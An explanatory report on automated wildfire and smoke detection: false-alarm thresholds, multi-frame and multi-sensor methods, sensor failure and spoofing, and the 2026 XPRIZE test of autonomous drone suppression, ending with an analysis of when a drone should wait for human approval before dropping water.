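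False alarms also depend on how a system combines the boxes into a score for the image. One alternative rule lets several weak boxes add up. If the three most confident boxes score *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃, the image scores 1 − (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)(1 − *c*₃), so three boxes at 0.2 give about 0.49. At the 5% target, this rule reduced false alarms to 1.9% for YOLOv8n and 1.2% for YOLOv5s. Ignoring very small boxes, on the theory that they are mostly noise, raised false alarms to about 20% at the 1% target, because some of those boxes marked distant fires.

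Even a 1.2% false-alarm rate would produce about 10,700 false alerts a day over the 893,000 daily sweeps assumed earlier for California. The real number would probably be lower, since many of D-Fire's fire-free images show things that are easy to mistake for fire. But neither model could get down to one false alarm in 10,000 images, at any threshold, without missing a large share of fires.

A change of season or camera can also make a calibrated threshold wrong. To deal with this, an earlier detector by Govil and colleagues adjusted its threshold according to the average score at the same time of day over the previous three days, which allowed for regular fog, haze and glare (described in Dewangan, Pande and colleagues, 2021, *FIgLib & SmokeyNet*). In a nine-day field test on 65 cameras in October 2019, 21% of the detector's notifications showed smoke from real fires, after the researchers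 had merged repeats within an hour. That is respectable precision for such a rare event. However, the researchers did not report how many fires the detector missed, and a threshold that rises with the afternoon haze makes a fire in that haze harder to detect.

### Waiting for smoke to persist

*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) tested filters on single images and then a rule that used several frames. The filters discard a detection if its confidence is too low, its box is implausibly large or small, or its colour is wrong. On the D-Fire test images, they reduced false alarms from 19.4% to 8.9%, but sensitivity fell from 89.7% to 53.6%. The colour filter accounted for 54% of the real fire and smoke detections discarded.

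That is a poor tradeoff, because the two models in the threshold test caught about 90% of fires on the same 4,306 images with false-alarm rates of about 1%. Training on other D-Fire images gave them an advantage, but the gap is large enough to suggest that using a model suited to its images helps more than adding filters afterwards.

The filters were only meant to prepare candidates for a persistence test. In the full system, a box counts as a fire only if it reappears in roughly the same place over several consecutive video frames. Dumitru and Spînu tested this on 24 clips with fire or smoke and 25 without, all from the public FIRESENSE video dataset. The unfiltered detector, which raised an alarm if any single frame triggered it, caught all 24 but also raised an alarm on 13 of the 25 others (52%). With the filters and the persistence rule, it caught 23 and raised one false alarm (4%).

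Part of the improvement comes from how the raw detector was scored, because a long clip gives it many chances to make a mistake. If it were wrong on 1% of frames, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 63% of 100-frame clips. Real systems also examine frame after frame, so they face the same problem, and ignoring isolated errors is a sensible way to address it.

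Persistence removed 12 of 13 false alarms, which is enough to show that it helped, but 49 clips are far too few to establish how often the finished system fails. It raised one false alarm in 25 harmless clips, so the 95% confidence interval for the true false-alarm rate runs from about 0.1% to 20%. It caught 23 of 24 fires, so the interval for sensitivity runs from about 79% to almost 100%. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one harmless clip in 10,000 causes a false alarm, researchers would need to test about 30,000 of them without a false alarm.

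A false-alarm rate per clip is also a poor guide to daily use. If each clip represented one minute of ordinary video, a 4% rate would mean about 58 false alarms per camera per day.

Requiring a detection to repeat in *k* consecutive images taken *t* apart delays the alarm by (*k* − 1) × *t*. Twenty frames of video at ten frames a second add about two seconds, which matters little even in a burning room. Three sweeps of a camera that rotates once every two minutes add four minutes. If a wildfire spreads outwards at a steady speed, its area grows with the square of time, so a fire confirmed 14 minutes after ignition covers almost twice the area it did at 10 minutes. California's cameras shorten this delay by stopping and zooming in on suspected smoke.

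Requiring a detection to persist across frames removes brief errors, such as flicker or passing glare, but does little about an object that looks like fire every time. In *Automating the Wildfire Detection and Scheduling Pipeline with Maneuverable Earth Observation Satellites* (2026), simulated satellite passes over land that reflected strongly at night produced false detections, and later passes removed all but the brightest. A steam vent or fog bank may cause the same problem for a camera on the ground.

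### Comparing an image with an earlier one

A model can also take two images from different times and learn which changes between them matter. *Reliable Smoke Detection via Optical Flow-Guided Feature Fusion and Transformer-Based Uncertainty Modeling* (Mahala, Khan and Kumar, 2025) combines the plume's appearance with its movement, which a single frame can't show. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes an airborne infrared detector built on a similar idea. One network picks out suspicious regions, and a second scores each region by comparing it with an earlier, fire-free view of the same place.

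SmokeyNet, a smoke detector from the University of California San Diego, also uses two images. Its developers, Dewangan and colleagues, trained it on FIgLib, a library of image sequences from fixed cameras in Southern California. Each sequence typically has one image a minute, from 40 minutes before a fire starts to 40 minutes after. SmokeyNet divides an image into 45 overlapping tiles. One part of the model extracts visual features from each tile and from the same tile a minute earlier, and a second part combines the two. A third part compares tiles across the whole image and produces a single score.

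The researchers tested the model on 62 fires that were not in its training data. It flagged 76.5% of the images with smoke, and its first correct alert came an average of 3.1 minutes after the fire started. Of the images it flagged, 89.8% contained smoke, but so did about half of all the test images. These figures imply that it flagged about 9% of smoke-free images. At that rate, a camera that takes 600 images in ten hours of daylight would produce about 54 false flags a day, though many would be consecutive images of the same bank of cloud.

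A version of SmokeyNet that used only one image, but still compared tiles across it, had a precision of 88.6% and caught 75.2% of smoky images, barely below the full model. Removing the tile comparison as well reduced precision to 81.6%. Adding a third image to the full model raised precision to 90.9% but made processing 56% slower. SmokeyNet therefore seems to gain more from the context around a plume than from an image taken a minute earlier.

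In the same tests, ResNet50, a standard image classifier, detected fires after one minute on average and flagged 90% of smoky images, but its precision was only 63%.

Low cloud was SmokeyNet's most common source of false alarms. The system missed one fire completely because the smoke rose behind a transmission tower. The test excluded 19 night fires and 10 black-and-white sequences. These exclusions matter because California's cameras have their biggest advantage over the public at night.

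Dewangan and colleagues also gave three experienced members of their laboratory one random image from each of the 62 fires, along with the preceding image. Their average precision was 93.5%, and they caught 74.4% of the smoky images. The comparison is a little unfair to them because an expert had labelled the images using the whole sequence, including later frames in which the smoke was obvious. Even so, a person who sees only two images may reject a real fire while it is small. The person confirming alerts needs a live view, a zoom or a later image, and the option of leaving an alert open.

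### General-purpose AI models as a second check

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, could in principle check a detector's alerts and use context to tell a barbecue from a house fire. Tests suggest they are not yet reliable enough to do this alone.

In the smoke test mentioned earlier, Zhao and colleagues ran six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on FIgLib images. From a single image, the models found 51% to 64% of the smoke. When also given an earlier, smoke-free image from the same camera, they found 55% to 74%, but four of the six raised more false alarms.

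Part of that gain came from the design of the test. The time between the two images differed systematically between smoky and clear cases, and every image had a printed timestamp. The researchers repeated the test on 168 images with matched gaps and hidden timestamps. Sensitivity rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points, but balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to smoky and clear images, rose by only 2.4 points. The frame-comparison baseline, which had flagged 92% of smoky frames in the original test, was only 54% accurate on the matched images, close to guessing.

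*SAFIRE* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of skills, using about 193,000 multiple-choice questions on 9,668 images from 20 kinds of scene, from forest fires and explosions to candles, incense and gas stoves. Ten open models with 8 to 38 billion parameters answered 61.9% of questions correctly on average, compared with 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The best model scored 65.7%.

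The averages by skill suggest where such a model might help. The models were right 90.3% of the time about whether people were present and 76.4% of the time when classifying the scene, but they scored only 57.6% on the position of the fire or smoke and 42.9% on spatial relations. A model that can't reliably locate a fire in relation to a building is a poor basis for deciding which exit to close. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference, lowering the score of a 9-billion-parameter model by 2.7 points and raising that of a 32-billion-parameter one by 0.3.

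SAFIRE probably understates what the best current systems can do, because it included none of the leading proprietary models and some of its reference answers are wrong. An AI model generated the answers, other models checked them, and people reviewed those that looked doubtful. In an audit of 2,800 questions, people judged 87.1% of the annotations accurate, so even a perfect model would probably score below 90%. Fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score by 7.8 points on images held back from its training.

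Neither test measures performance at realistic base rates. *SmokeBench* (2025), another test built on FIgLib, has the same limitation because 5,046 of its images show smoke and 1,000 do not. A model could classify all 1,000 smoke-free images correctly and still have an actual false-alarm rate of about 0.3%.

A second model used to check the first analyzes the same image, so fog that causes a false alarm in the first model may also cause one in the second. A different kind of sensor may fail for different reasons.

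### The arithmetic of a second sensor

Suppose a hypothetical camera detects 90% of fires and raises a false alarm in 1% of fire-free periods, while a nearby gas sensor detects 80% and raises a false alarm in 2%. If their errors are independent, the chance that both detect a real fire is 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%, and the chance that both raise a false alarm in the same period is 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02%. Requiring both to report a fire therefore reduces the camera's false alarms by a factor of 50, but misses 28% of fires instead of 10%.

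The system could instead accept an alarm from either detector. It would then miss a fire only if both detectors missed it, which happens in 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%, of fires. Sensitivity rises to 98%, and the false-alarm rate rises to 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or 2.98%.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose dust that resembles smoke on camera also triggers the gas sensor in half of the camera's false alarms. The camera and gas sensor then give false alarms together in 0.5% of periods, 25 times as often as if their errors were independent.

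| Rule | Sensitivity | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, shared dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| Gas sensor alone | 80% | 2% | 2% |
| Both must report | 72% | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| Either may report | 98% | 2.98% | 2.5% |

Dependence affects sensitivity much less than it affects false alarms. The share of fires that both instruments report must be between 70% and 80%, however their misses overlap, but their joint false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to 1%. The designer can't determine where in that range the combined system will fall by testing each sensor separately.

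Requiring both and accepting either are crude rules, because they treat the two sensors as equally informative. Likelihood ratios allow for the difference. A sensor's likelihood ratio is the probability of its report if there is a fire, divided by the probability of the same report if there is none. With independent errors, the ratios multiply:

odds of fire after the reports = odds before × ratio for the camera × ratio for the gas sensor

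A camera alarm has a ratio of 0.90/0.01, or 90, and a gas sensor alarm has a ratio of 0.80/0.02, or 40. Together they multiply the odds of a fire by 3,600. The absence of an alarm from a working sensor is evidence against a fire. For the gas sensor, that ratio is 0.20/0.98, or about 0.2, so a camera alarm without a gas sensor alarm still multiplies the odds by about 18.

A second alarm adds much less evidence when the sensors' errors tend to occur together. If the initial odds of fire are 1 to 10,000, the camera's alarm alone raises the probability to about 0.9%. If both sensors report and their errors are independent, the probability is 26%. With the shared dust, the combined likelihood ratio is only 0.72/0.005, or 144, and the probability is 1.4%. Wrongly assuming independence wouldn't change the decision to fly the drone in the earlier example, because that flight was worth making above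 0.1%. But for an action with a threshold of 25%, it would lead the system to act when it shouldn't.

Dust is a shared cause of false alarms here, and a shared cause can also put several sensors out of service at once. If three sensors are each out 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three are out together 0.0001% of the time. If they also share a power supply that is out 0.1% of the time, all three are out at least 0.1% of the time, about 1,000 times as often. A fourth sensor on the same supply would hardly help. A separate battery, a different radio link or an instrument that responds to something other than particles would help more.

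### SmokeyNet with weather and satellite data

*Multimodal Wildland Fire Smoke Detection* (Bhamra, Anantha Ramaprasad and colleagues, 2023) added two sources of data to SmokeyNet. The first was fire detections from GOES-16 and GOES-17, weather satellites that each monitor a fixed part of the Earth continuously. The second was temperature, humidity and wind measurements from the three weather stations nearest to each camera in the direction it faced.

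The first attempt to combine sources used a majority vote among the camera model, the satellites and a separate weather model. This lowered the detector's sensitivity from 72% to 60% and its precision from 94% to 89%.

The majority vote allowed two weak sources to overrule the camera model, the only good detector. The published results imply that about 63% of the images in this test showed smoke, so random guesses would be right about 63% of the time when they reported smoke. The weather model's precision was 62%, which means its likelihood ratio was about 1 and its vote contained almost no information. The camera model's ratio was about 9. GOES-16 had very high precision but detected only 21% of the smoky images.

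The researchers then trained a model to choose the weights, but it relied mainly on the camera and performed no better than the camera alone. *Firing Up Fire Detection Efforts with Deep Learning Models* (Bendjennat and Bruch, 2023), from the university's supercomputer centre, also reports that both extra sources were weak signals.

Feeding the weather measurements directly into SmokeyNet worked slightly better. Averaged over eight training runs, the time to detect smoke fell from 4.70 to 4.06 minutes and sensitivity rose from 68.0% to 71.2%, while precision fell from 90.4% to 88.2%. As a control, the researchers replaced the weather data with random numbers. Precision fell by the same amount, but sensitivity and detection time did not improve, which suggests that the weather data helped. The evidence is weak, because detection times varied by about 0.9 minutes from one run to the next, more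 than the 0.64-minute improvement.

Detection time fell by nearly 14 percent, and sensitivity rose by 3.2 percentage points. The subtitle of the centre's announcement describes the drop in detection time as a "nearly 14 percent increase in initial smoke detection".

Unlike a second smoke sensor, weather data belongs in the odds of a fire estimated before any reports arrive, because a hot, dry wind makes fire more likely but doesn't show that one has started. Satellite detections are evidence of fire, but they were hard to match to camera images. Bhamra and colleagues had to count a satellite detection as a match if it fell within 35 miles (56 km) of the camera, in its field of view, and within a 20-minute window. Criteria this loose could match an image to a different fire.

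### TERRA: combining reports from many small sensors

Sending raw readings from cheap sensors uses battery power and radio time, but sending only a yes or no discards information. *TERRA* (Kazemi and McCann, 2026) compares two compromises. In the first, each sensor calculates its own probability of fire and sends it in 6 bits, and the receiver averages the probabilities for each region. In the second, each sensor sends 24 bits encoding four numbers that a neural network has learned to extract from its readings, and another network at the receiver combines them.

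They used recordings from the nine-sensor test room described earlier, where cable, candles, cotton and wood were burned. Each sensor's report was based on about two minutes of readings, including gases, particles, temperature and ultraviolet light. With all nine reports available and a false-alarm rate of no more than 1%, both designs missed 1.8% of the fire periods.

Most of the benefit came from the first few sensors. Kazemi and McCann measured performance with the area under the precision-recall curve, a score that reaches 1 when the system ranks every fire period above every harmless one. The averaged probabilities scored 0.914 with one report, 0.976 with three, 0.983 with five and 0.987 with nine.

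These results come from only 12 experimental fires, three of each type, in one room. The labels recorded whether each period belonged to a fire experiment, not whether the fire had started by then, so the study can't show how quickly either design would raise an alarm. Kazemi and McCann present it as a proof of concept that still needs outdoor trials.

Averaging could also work badly outdoors, because smoke that would soon reach every sensor in a small room may reach only one in a forest. If that sensor gives a 95% probability of fire and eight others give 5% each, the average is 15%, and a system with a 50% threshold would not raise an alarm. A receiver that keeps the highest report, or one that accounts for wind direction and the distance between sensors, would preserve the signal. However, keeping the highest report would also pass on every false alarm from a single faulty sensor.

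### When sensors and messages fail

Small forest sensors, such as Dryad's gas sensors, have to work unattended in heat, rain and dust. They fail in several ways, and each kind of failure affects the combined judgement differently.

TERRA tolerated lost messages well. With half the messages missing at random, its score for the averaged probabilities fell only from 0.987 to 0.979. With 70% missing, it fell to 0.926. Losses in a real fire are unlikely to be random, since smoke, heat and power cuts affect neighbouring sensors together, and losing four sensors around the fire is much worse than losing four of nine at random.

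A sensor with a flat battery sends no data, and nearby sensors may soon fail too if a crew installed them all on the same day. Regular voltage reports give the operator time to replace batteries before they run out. Staggering the replacements prevents a whole area from losing its sensors at once.

A sensor's reading for clean air can drift as the device ages or collects dirt. Upward drift produces false alarms, and downward drift hides real fires with no outward sign of a fault. TERRA corrects for differences between sensors by comparing each one with its own readings in clean air, but a correction made at installation would gradually go out of date. Updating it from the past few days of readings would remove slow drift, whereas updating it every few minutes would be dangerous because the system could come to treat a smouldering fire as clean air.

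Fire can destroy a sensor or degrade it while it continues to report. Baydemir lists radiant heat and smoke in front of the optics among the physical causes of failure, and argues that a system should account for the condition of its sensors when it combines their readings. For example, a camera in thick smoke should count for less, because a no-fire result from it is then weak evidence.

**False or spoofed messages.** Kazemi and McCann added false messages with random contents. When these made up 60% of everything the receiver decoded, the design that averaged probabilities missed 5.3% of fire periods at a false-alarm rate of no more than 1%, and the design that sent learned numbers missed 16.6%. They suggest that a false probability can do only limited damage because it must lie between 0 and 1, while a false set of learned numbers can be unlike anything the receiver has processed before.

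An attacker could choose false reports to push the average up or down. If nine real sensors each report a 5% probability of fire and the attacker adds nine false reports of 100%, the average rises to about 53%. False reports of zero could hide a real fire. TERRA's messages carry a region but no permanent device identity. This saves radio capacity, but the receiver cannot ensure that each device is counted only once. Digital signatures could exclude messages from unknown transmitters, but they would not stop someone from holding a smoking rag under a genuine sensor. An action with serious consequences therefore still needs evidence from another source.

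Missing data also affected the SmokeyNet project. The weather stations offered 23 kinds of measurement, but Bhamra and colleagues used only those with less than 5% of values missing. They also left out 15 fires that had no matching weather data. These exclusions are reasonable in a study, but a working system has to handle fires even when a weather station is offline.

### How to read a silent sensor

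A clean-air reading from a working sensor is evidence against a fire. If a sensor sends no data, it may have lost its connection, run out of power or burned, and the missing data alone isn't enough to determine which.

TERRA's sensors transmit at times that do not depend on whether there is a fire, so the receiver doesn't treat one missing report as a sign of safety. But if no reports arrive from a region, the experiments set its probability of fire to zero. On a commander's map, a region where every sensor has burned would then look the same as one where every sensor reports clean air. Message loss could also leave a region with no reports. With 90% of messages lost at random, all nine reports from a region would disappear 39% of the time.

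When a system's data are missing or contradictory, a better fallback state is "unknown", shown with the last reading and its age. If the last reading showed rising smoke, the alarm should stay on after the sensor stops reporting.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a sensor's silence suggests a fire. Suppose a sensor fails to report 2% of the time in normal conditions and 60% of the time when a fire is close. Silence then multiplies the odds of fire by 30. If the probability of fire was 1 in 10,000, it rises to about 0.3%, which is high enough to justify turning a camera towards the sensor or sending the drone in the earlier example, but far too low to justify an evacuation.

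Suppose a storm has silenced 40% of the network. If a nearby fire would still knock out 60% of the remaining sensors, 76% would be silent near a fire and 40% elsewhere. Silence would be only 1.9 times as likely near a fire, which makes it very weak evidence of one. The system therefore has to account for how much of the network is down before it treats any single silent sensor as a sign of fire. Several neighbouring sensors that go silent one after another in the direction of the wind would be stronger evidence, unless they all depend on the same radio gateway.

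If sensors transmit only when they detect smoke, operators cannot distinguish a failed sensor from a working one that has detected no smoke. Engineers usually add a heartbeat, a short message sent at fixed intervals to confirm that the device is working. With an hourly heartbeat, up to an hour can pass before anyone learns that a sensor has failed. A shorter interval uses more power and radio capacity.

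Heartbeat messages also go missing for harmless reasons. If 1,000 sensors each lose 2% of their hourly messages, the operator sees about 20 gaps an hour. Alerting the operator only after two missed messages in a row reduces this to about one alert every two and a half hours, if the losses are independent, but the system then takes an hour longer to detect a burned sensor.

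## The 2026 XPRIZE test of wildfire response without human intervention

In California's camera network, software flags smoke and people decide what to send. In June 2026, XPRIZE, a nonprofit that offers large cash prizes for solving technical problems, held a contest in Nenana, Alaska, that challenged teams to find, check and put out a wildfire with no human intervention. Nobody won the grand prize, but the contest is one of the few public tests of machines that release water or retardant on a fire without a person's approval.

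### The task

To win the $3.5 million grand prize, a system had to detect and suppress a high-risk fire within 10 minutes, in an area of 1,000 square kilometres (386 square miles), without disturbing any decoy fires, according to XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation*. XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026) adds that each team had to watch the area for eight hours and respond to up to three controlled fires. The decoys were barbecues and campfires. Mouallem's *How to win an XPRIZE* reports that volunteers from the University of Alaska lit them and stood nearby to put out any fire that the machines missed. Axios' *Xprize launches $11-million contest to transform how world fights wildfires* (2023) describes the same area, time limit and decoys, so the organisers had not made the main task easier since the launch.

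The University of Bristol's *Bristol robotics experts reach global $5M XPRIZE Wildfire finals in Alaska* gives a smaller area, 700 square kilometres, while Robohub's *AURA Foresight Reaches Global XPRIZE Wildfire Finals in Alaska* (2026), about the same team, gives 1,000. The lower figure may not be a mistake, because PG&E's *Meet the Future of Autonomous Wildfire Response* (2026) compares the area to San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose combined, which have about 730 square kilometres of land. XPRIZE used 1,000 again when it announced the awards, so that figure is better supported, although the teams may have covered a smaller area on the day.

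Either area is very large for small drones. A circle of 1,000 square kilometres has a radius of about 18 km. If detecting and checking a fire took five of the ten minutes, a drone at the centre would have to fly at about 215 km/h to reach the edge in the other five. At 80 km/h, a more typical speed for a multirotor drone, it would cover 6.7 km. A team would then need at least eight launch sites, and a drone that flew the full 6.7 km would have no time left to put the fire out.

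### How each system confirms a fire

Dryad Networks, a German company, first detects fires with solar-powered Silvanet sensors, which measure volatile organic compounds, carbon monoxide and fine particles. The sensors relay messages to one another by radio until they reach a network connection. When a sensor reports a possible fire, a Silvaguard observation drone takes off and looks for it with infrared and ordinary cameras. A second drone then drops up to 100 litres of liquid, according to Dryad Networks (2026). The cameras are used to confirm the sensor's alarm. Because they respond to different things than the sensor does, dust that causes a false alarm in the sensor is unlikely to cause one in the infrared camera as well.

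The weak point is the distance between sensors. Dryad used 170 sensors in Alaska. If they were spread evenly over 1,000 square kilometres, they would be about 2.4 km apart, and the average fire would start about 900 metres from the nearest one. In a light wind of 2 metres per second, gas would take nearly eight minutes to travel that far, and the wind would have to be blowing towards the sensor. Dryad may have clustered its sensors where it expected fires, but it doesn't describe the layout in its accounts of the trial.

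Anduril, an American defence company, detects heat with infrared sensors on its Sentry towers and some of its aircraft. Computer vision picks out possible fires, and a program called Lattice Fire combines detections that seem to come from the same fire. Once the program classifies a fire as real, it sends the nearest Ghost-X drone, which checks the location with its own infrared sensor and drops balls of fire retardant. The towers and other aircraft keep scanning for spot fires, new fires that start near the first.

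Anduril's system confirms a fire twice, once when Lattice matches detections from different sensors and again when the drone approaches. XPRIZE's recap does not explain how many sensors must detect a fire before Lattice confirms it, or what Lattice does when their readings conflict. Many of these sensors detect heat, so sun-warmed rock could cause false detections by several of them at once.

AURA Foresight, a group of universities, companies and a fire service, mostly from Britain and Australia, used off-the-shelf equipment. It mounted cameras on boom lifts, the raised platforms that builders use, to watch for smoke. Software first estimated the fire's position by finding where a camera's line of sight met the ground on a digital terrain map. A second camera refined the estimate by triangulation. A small DJI Mavic drone then flew to the spot with a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder,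 and an image model classified the fire as a target or a decoy. If it was a target, larger drones would attack it.

This system confirms a fire by how it looks from close range. The University of Sheffield's *Tackling wildfires with AI and swarms of UAVs* shows part of an earlier version, which drew boxes around flame and smoke in video from four drones, an easier task than deciding whether a fire is dangerous.

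### Why a campfire is a hard test

A campfire gives off gas, smoke and heat, so a gas sensor and an infrared camera could both detect it correctly, but the system would still be wrong to attack it. California's staff face a similar problem with farmers' crop fires. Adding more sensors of the same kinds does little to help determine whether a fire is a threat.

Size and movement may help a drone tell a hazardous fire from a decoy. XPRIZE proposed an early version of the test to its online community, with one hazardous fire and several small, stationary decoys. The 10 minutes would start when the hazardous fire began to move or reached 2 metres across. A drone can measure both size and movement by comparing thermal images taken a short time apart.

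However, in its awards announcement, XPRIZE (2026) counts the 10 minutes from ignition. A wildfire a few minutes old may be no bigger than a campfire, so the earlier a system finds it, the less its size helps to tell the two apart. Waiting to see whether the fire grows uses up the time gained by early detection. Neither the recap nor the announcement gives the size of the target fires, so it is hard to judge how difficult they were to tell from the decoys.

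The University of Maryland's *Team Crossfire Continues to Build Autonomous Wildfire Suppression Systems Despite Semifinals Loss* describes a semifinalist that trained a model on 40,000 images to distinguish high-risk fires from decoys, then used thermal cameras to check that something was burning. In its test, the system located pallet fires to within a metre. A person still operated the drone that made the drop, with guidance from a second drone overhead.

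A model like this may learn to recognise a barbecue without learning to judge whether a fire is likely to spread. An abandoned campfire in dry grass is dangerous, while a large moving fire may be a burn that foresters started on purpose. Software could settle some of these cases by checking a map of campsites or a list of burn permits. Phoning the landowner would settle others, but that requires a person and takes time.

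### What happened in Alaska

PG&E reports that 13 semifinalist teams demonstrated their systems in the field in late 2025, and XPRIZE named five finalists in January 2026. Only three teams completed the programme in Alaska, and one of them was a late replacement.

FireSwarm Solutions, a Canadian company, withdrew to focus on bringing its system to market, its co-founder told Mouallem. Data Blanket also dropped out. AURA Foresight, which combined two former semifinalists, took a vacant place a few weeks before the finals. Wildfire Quest, a partnership between high-school students and drone companies, travelled to Alaska but withdrew hours before its test. The US Federal Aviation Administration had not approved its original suppressant capsule, so the team had improvised with sealed bags of water. XPRIZE would not tell Mouallem why the team withdrew. Dryad postponed its trial because equipment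 arrived late.

Anduril's trial was on 19 June. Its system failed to detect either of the first two fires, and less than two hours remained by the time the judges met. They told the company it could withdraw, demonstrate only the suppression drones, or try a third fire, and it chose to try a third fire.

XPRIZE's awards announcement does not report how that attempt ended. Anduril won a separate $1 million bonus for "rapid and precise" detection, so it probably detected at least one fire during the finals. It did not win the grand prize, so the third attempt presumably fell short of the full task. The bonus is hard to reconcile with Anduril missing two of at most three fires, unless the judges considered earlier tests or how precisely the system located what it did detect.

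Mouallem says Anduril struggled to get consistent detections across its machines. If Lattice acted only when several sensors detected a fire, it would be expected to miss some fires, because that rule reduces sensitivity as well as false alarms. A fault in one sensor or a poor view of the site could also explain the misses.

Dryad reported more success. In July it said its sensors had detected a small fire within minutes and its drones had "located and attacked" it. In September, Dryad Networks' *Dryad Wins International XPRIZE Wildfire Award for Autonomous Wildfire Detection and Suppression* (2026) reported that detecting and verifying the fire took "12 minutes or less" and that the suppression drone hit it accurately. Neither account states that the fire went out. If detection and verification took close to 12 minutes, the 10-minute limit had passed before the suppression drone could drop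 its load.

AURA Foresight met XPRIZE's 10-minute detection gate. Neither XPRIZE nor the trade magazine T&D World reports that the team suppressed a fire. The University of Sheffield, a member of the team, wrote after the finals that there was "still a lot to do for autonomous systems".

| Team | Detection | Suppression | Decoys | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | Missed its first two fires; won the detection bonus | No result given | No result given | $1.2 million, plus $1 million bonus |
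| Dryad | Detected and verified in 12 minutes or less | Hit the fire; not reported as extinguished | Ignored, according to Dryad | $800,000 |
| AURA Foresight | Within 10 minutes | No result given | No result given | $500,000 |

The three teams did not share the grand prize, although their awards add up to the same amount, $3.5 million. The judges published a one-sentence explanation for each team. They credited Anduril with connecting cameras, sensors and drones in one path from detection to suppression, Dryad with demonstrating end-to-end autonomy, and AURA Foresight with persistent autonomous detection.

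XPRIZE's recap and announcement omit most of what an outside engineer would need to judge reliability, including how many fires each team faced, how long each step took, whether any fire went out before a volunteer reached it, and how often a drone flew to something harmless. They also omit the number of decoys, which makes it hard to interpret Dryad's statement that it ignored "any decoy fires". The system passed a real test if, for example, a decoy burned a kilometre upwind of the nearest sensor and the observation drone inspected it and turned back. But the system would also have ignored a decoy whose gas never reached a sensor, and that would not show whether it can tell decoys from real fires.

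### What so small a trial can support

Each team faced at most three fires, too few to give more than a very rough estimate of how often its system would work. Even if a system had detected all three, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 29% to 100%. Anduril's two misses are also weak evidence that its system is poor, because a system that detects 80% of fires would still miss two in a row 4% of the time. If Anduril's system then detected a third fire, the interval would run from about 1% to 91%.

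Eight hours is also too short to measure the rate of false alarms. If a system launched no drones by mistake in that time, its true rate could still be as high as nine false launches a day (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Fires were also far more common in the trial than in daily life. California had 8,036 fires in 2025, or one every 19 days for each 1,000 square kilometres, so the trial's three fires in eight hours were about two months' worth. A system that launched by mistake once a day could do well in the Nenana trial but would make about 19 false launches for every real fire in an average 1,000 square kilometres of California.

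The teams also knew that fires were coming. Engineers had just set up the equipment and were there to watch it, whereas sensors in a forest have to work for years despite dirt, failing batteries and winter weather.

XPRIZE chose the site partly because few people live there, and it describes the trial as a step before testing near homes. The Alaska Center for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Integration, part of the University of Alaska Fairbanks, managed the airspace throughout. These precautions were sensible for experimental aircraft, but they removed some of the main ways a mistake could hurt someone. Over a real wildfire, a drone may have to share airspace with firefighting planes and helicopters.

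The water a drone drops is also a hazard, since 100 litres weighs 100 kilograms. The decoys tested whether a system would mistake a barbecue or campfire for a wildfire, and that mistake is the most likely to injure someone because people are usually beside these fires. XPRIZE's descriptions of the three systems do not mention a check for people below the drone before it drops its load. The teams may have had one, since the finals also assessed safety, but anyone considering using these systems near a campsite would need to know how well it works.

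If Dryad's account is accurate, the trial shows that sensors, an inspection drone and a suppression drone have responded to a fire in sequence at least once, in rough country and without human intervention. This was a harder test than placing a burning wheelbarrow three metres from a gas sensor, but it doesn't show how often the system would succeed.

### Whether waiting for approval forfeits the chance

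The main argument for full automation is that drones can carry so little that they have to reach a fire early. Carsten Brinkschulte, Dryad's chief executive, and XPRIZE, in its recap, both say that drones can suppress a small ignition but are largely ineffective once a fire has grown out of control. If drones have only a few minutes to put a fire out, waiting for someone to approve the drop could take too long.

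A drone's load has less effect the longer a fire has been spreading. Suppose a fire spreads outwards in a circle at 1 metre a minute and burns mostly along its edge. After five minutes the edge is 31 metres long, and 100 litres provides 3.2 litres for each metre. After seven minutes it provides 2.3 litres, and after ten only 1.6. Waiting from minute five to minute seven would reduce the drone's effect by more than a quarter. The loss would be larger in wind or on a slope.

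A person can decide whether to approve the drop while the suppression drone is flying to the fire. If the flight takes three minutes, someone has up to three minutes to look at the inspection drone's pictures before approval delays anything. Only the drop is irreversible, so sending the drone at once and asking for approval before the drop would keep most of the speed of full automation and still let someone notice that the fire is a family's campfire.

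Based on the reported times, detection seems to have been a bigger obstacle in Alaska than human approval. Dryad's system needed up to 12 minutes to detect and verify its fire with no people involved, and Anduril's system didn't detect its first two fires. For systems at this stage, faster and more reliable detection would probably save more time than removing a 30-second check.

Requiring human approval would delay the response longer if nobody answered. A remote forest may not have a connection good enough to send pictures, and a lightning storm can start dozens of fires in an afternoon, more than one operator can check. With a timed veto, the system would act unless an operator objected within a set time, so it could still respond if the operator was absent. But nobody could use the veto if the connection failed, so the system would need a rule for that case in advance.

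Whether the drone should wait for human approval before making a drop depends on where the fire is. In an invented example, the inspection drone calculates an 80% chance that a fire is dangerous, in a forest where a mistaken drop would cost $5,000 on average. Waiting a minute for approval lowers the chance of stopping a dangerous fire by 5 percentage points, and an escaped fire does $1 million of damage, so the delay costs an average of $50,000 if the fire is dangerous. The drone should drop at once, because the expected cost of doing so is $1,000 (20% of $5,000), compared with $40,000 (80% of $50,000) for waiting.

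Now suppose the fire is beside a campsite and has only a 30% chance of being dangerous, while a mistaken drop has a 5% chance of killing someone. If society values preventing a death at $10 million, a mistaken drop costs $500,000 on average. Dropping immediately then has an average cost of $350,000, compared with $15,000 for waiting. The drone should hover until a person answers, or a crew should go instead.

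A system can also be useful if it only locates fires and leaves the firefighting to a crew. XPRIZE describes a 10-minute response as four times faster than current best practice, which implies that the best responses now take about 40 minutes. A gas sensor and an inspection drone that gave the crew a confirmed location after 12 minutes could save much of that time.

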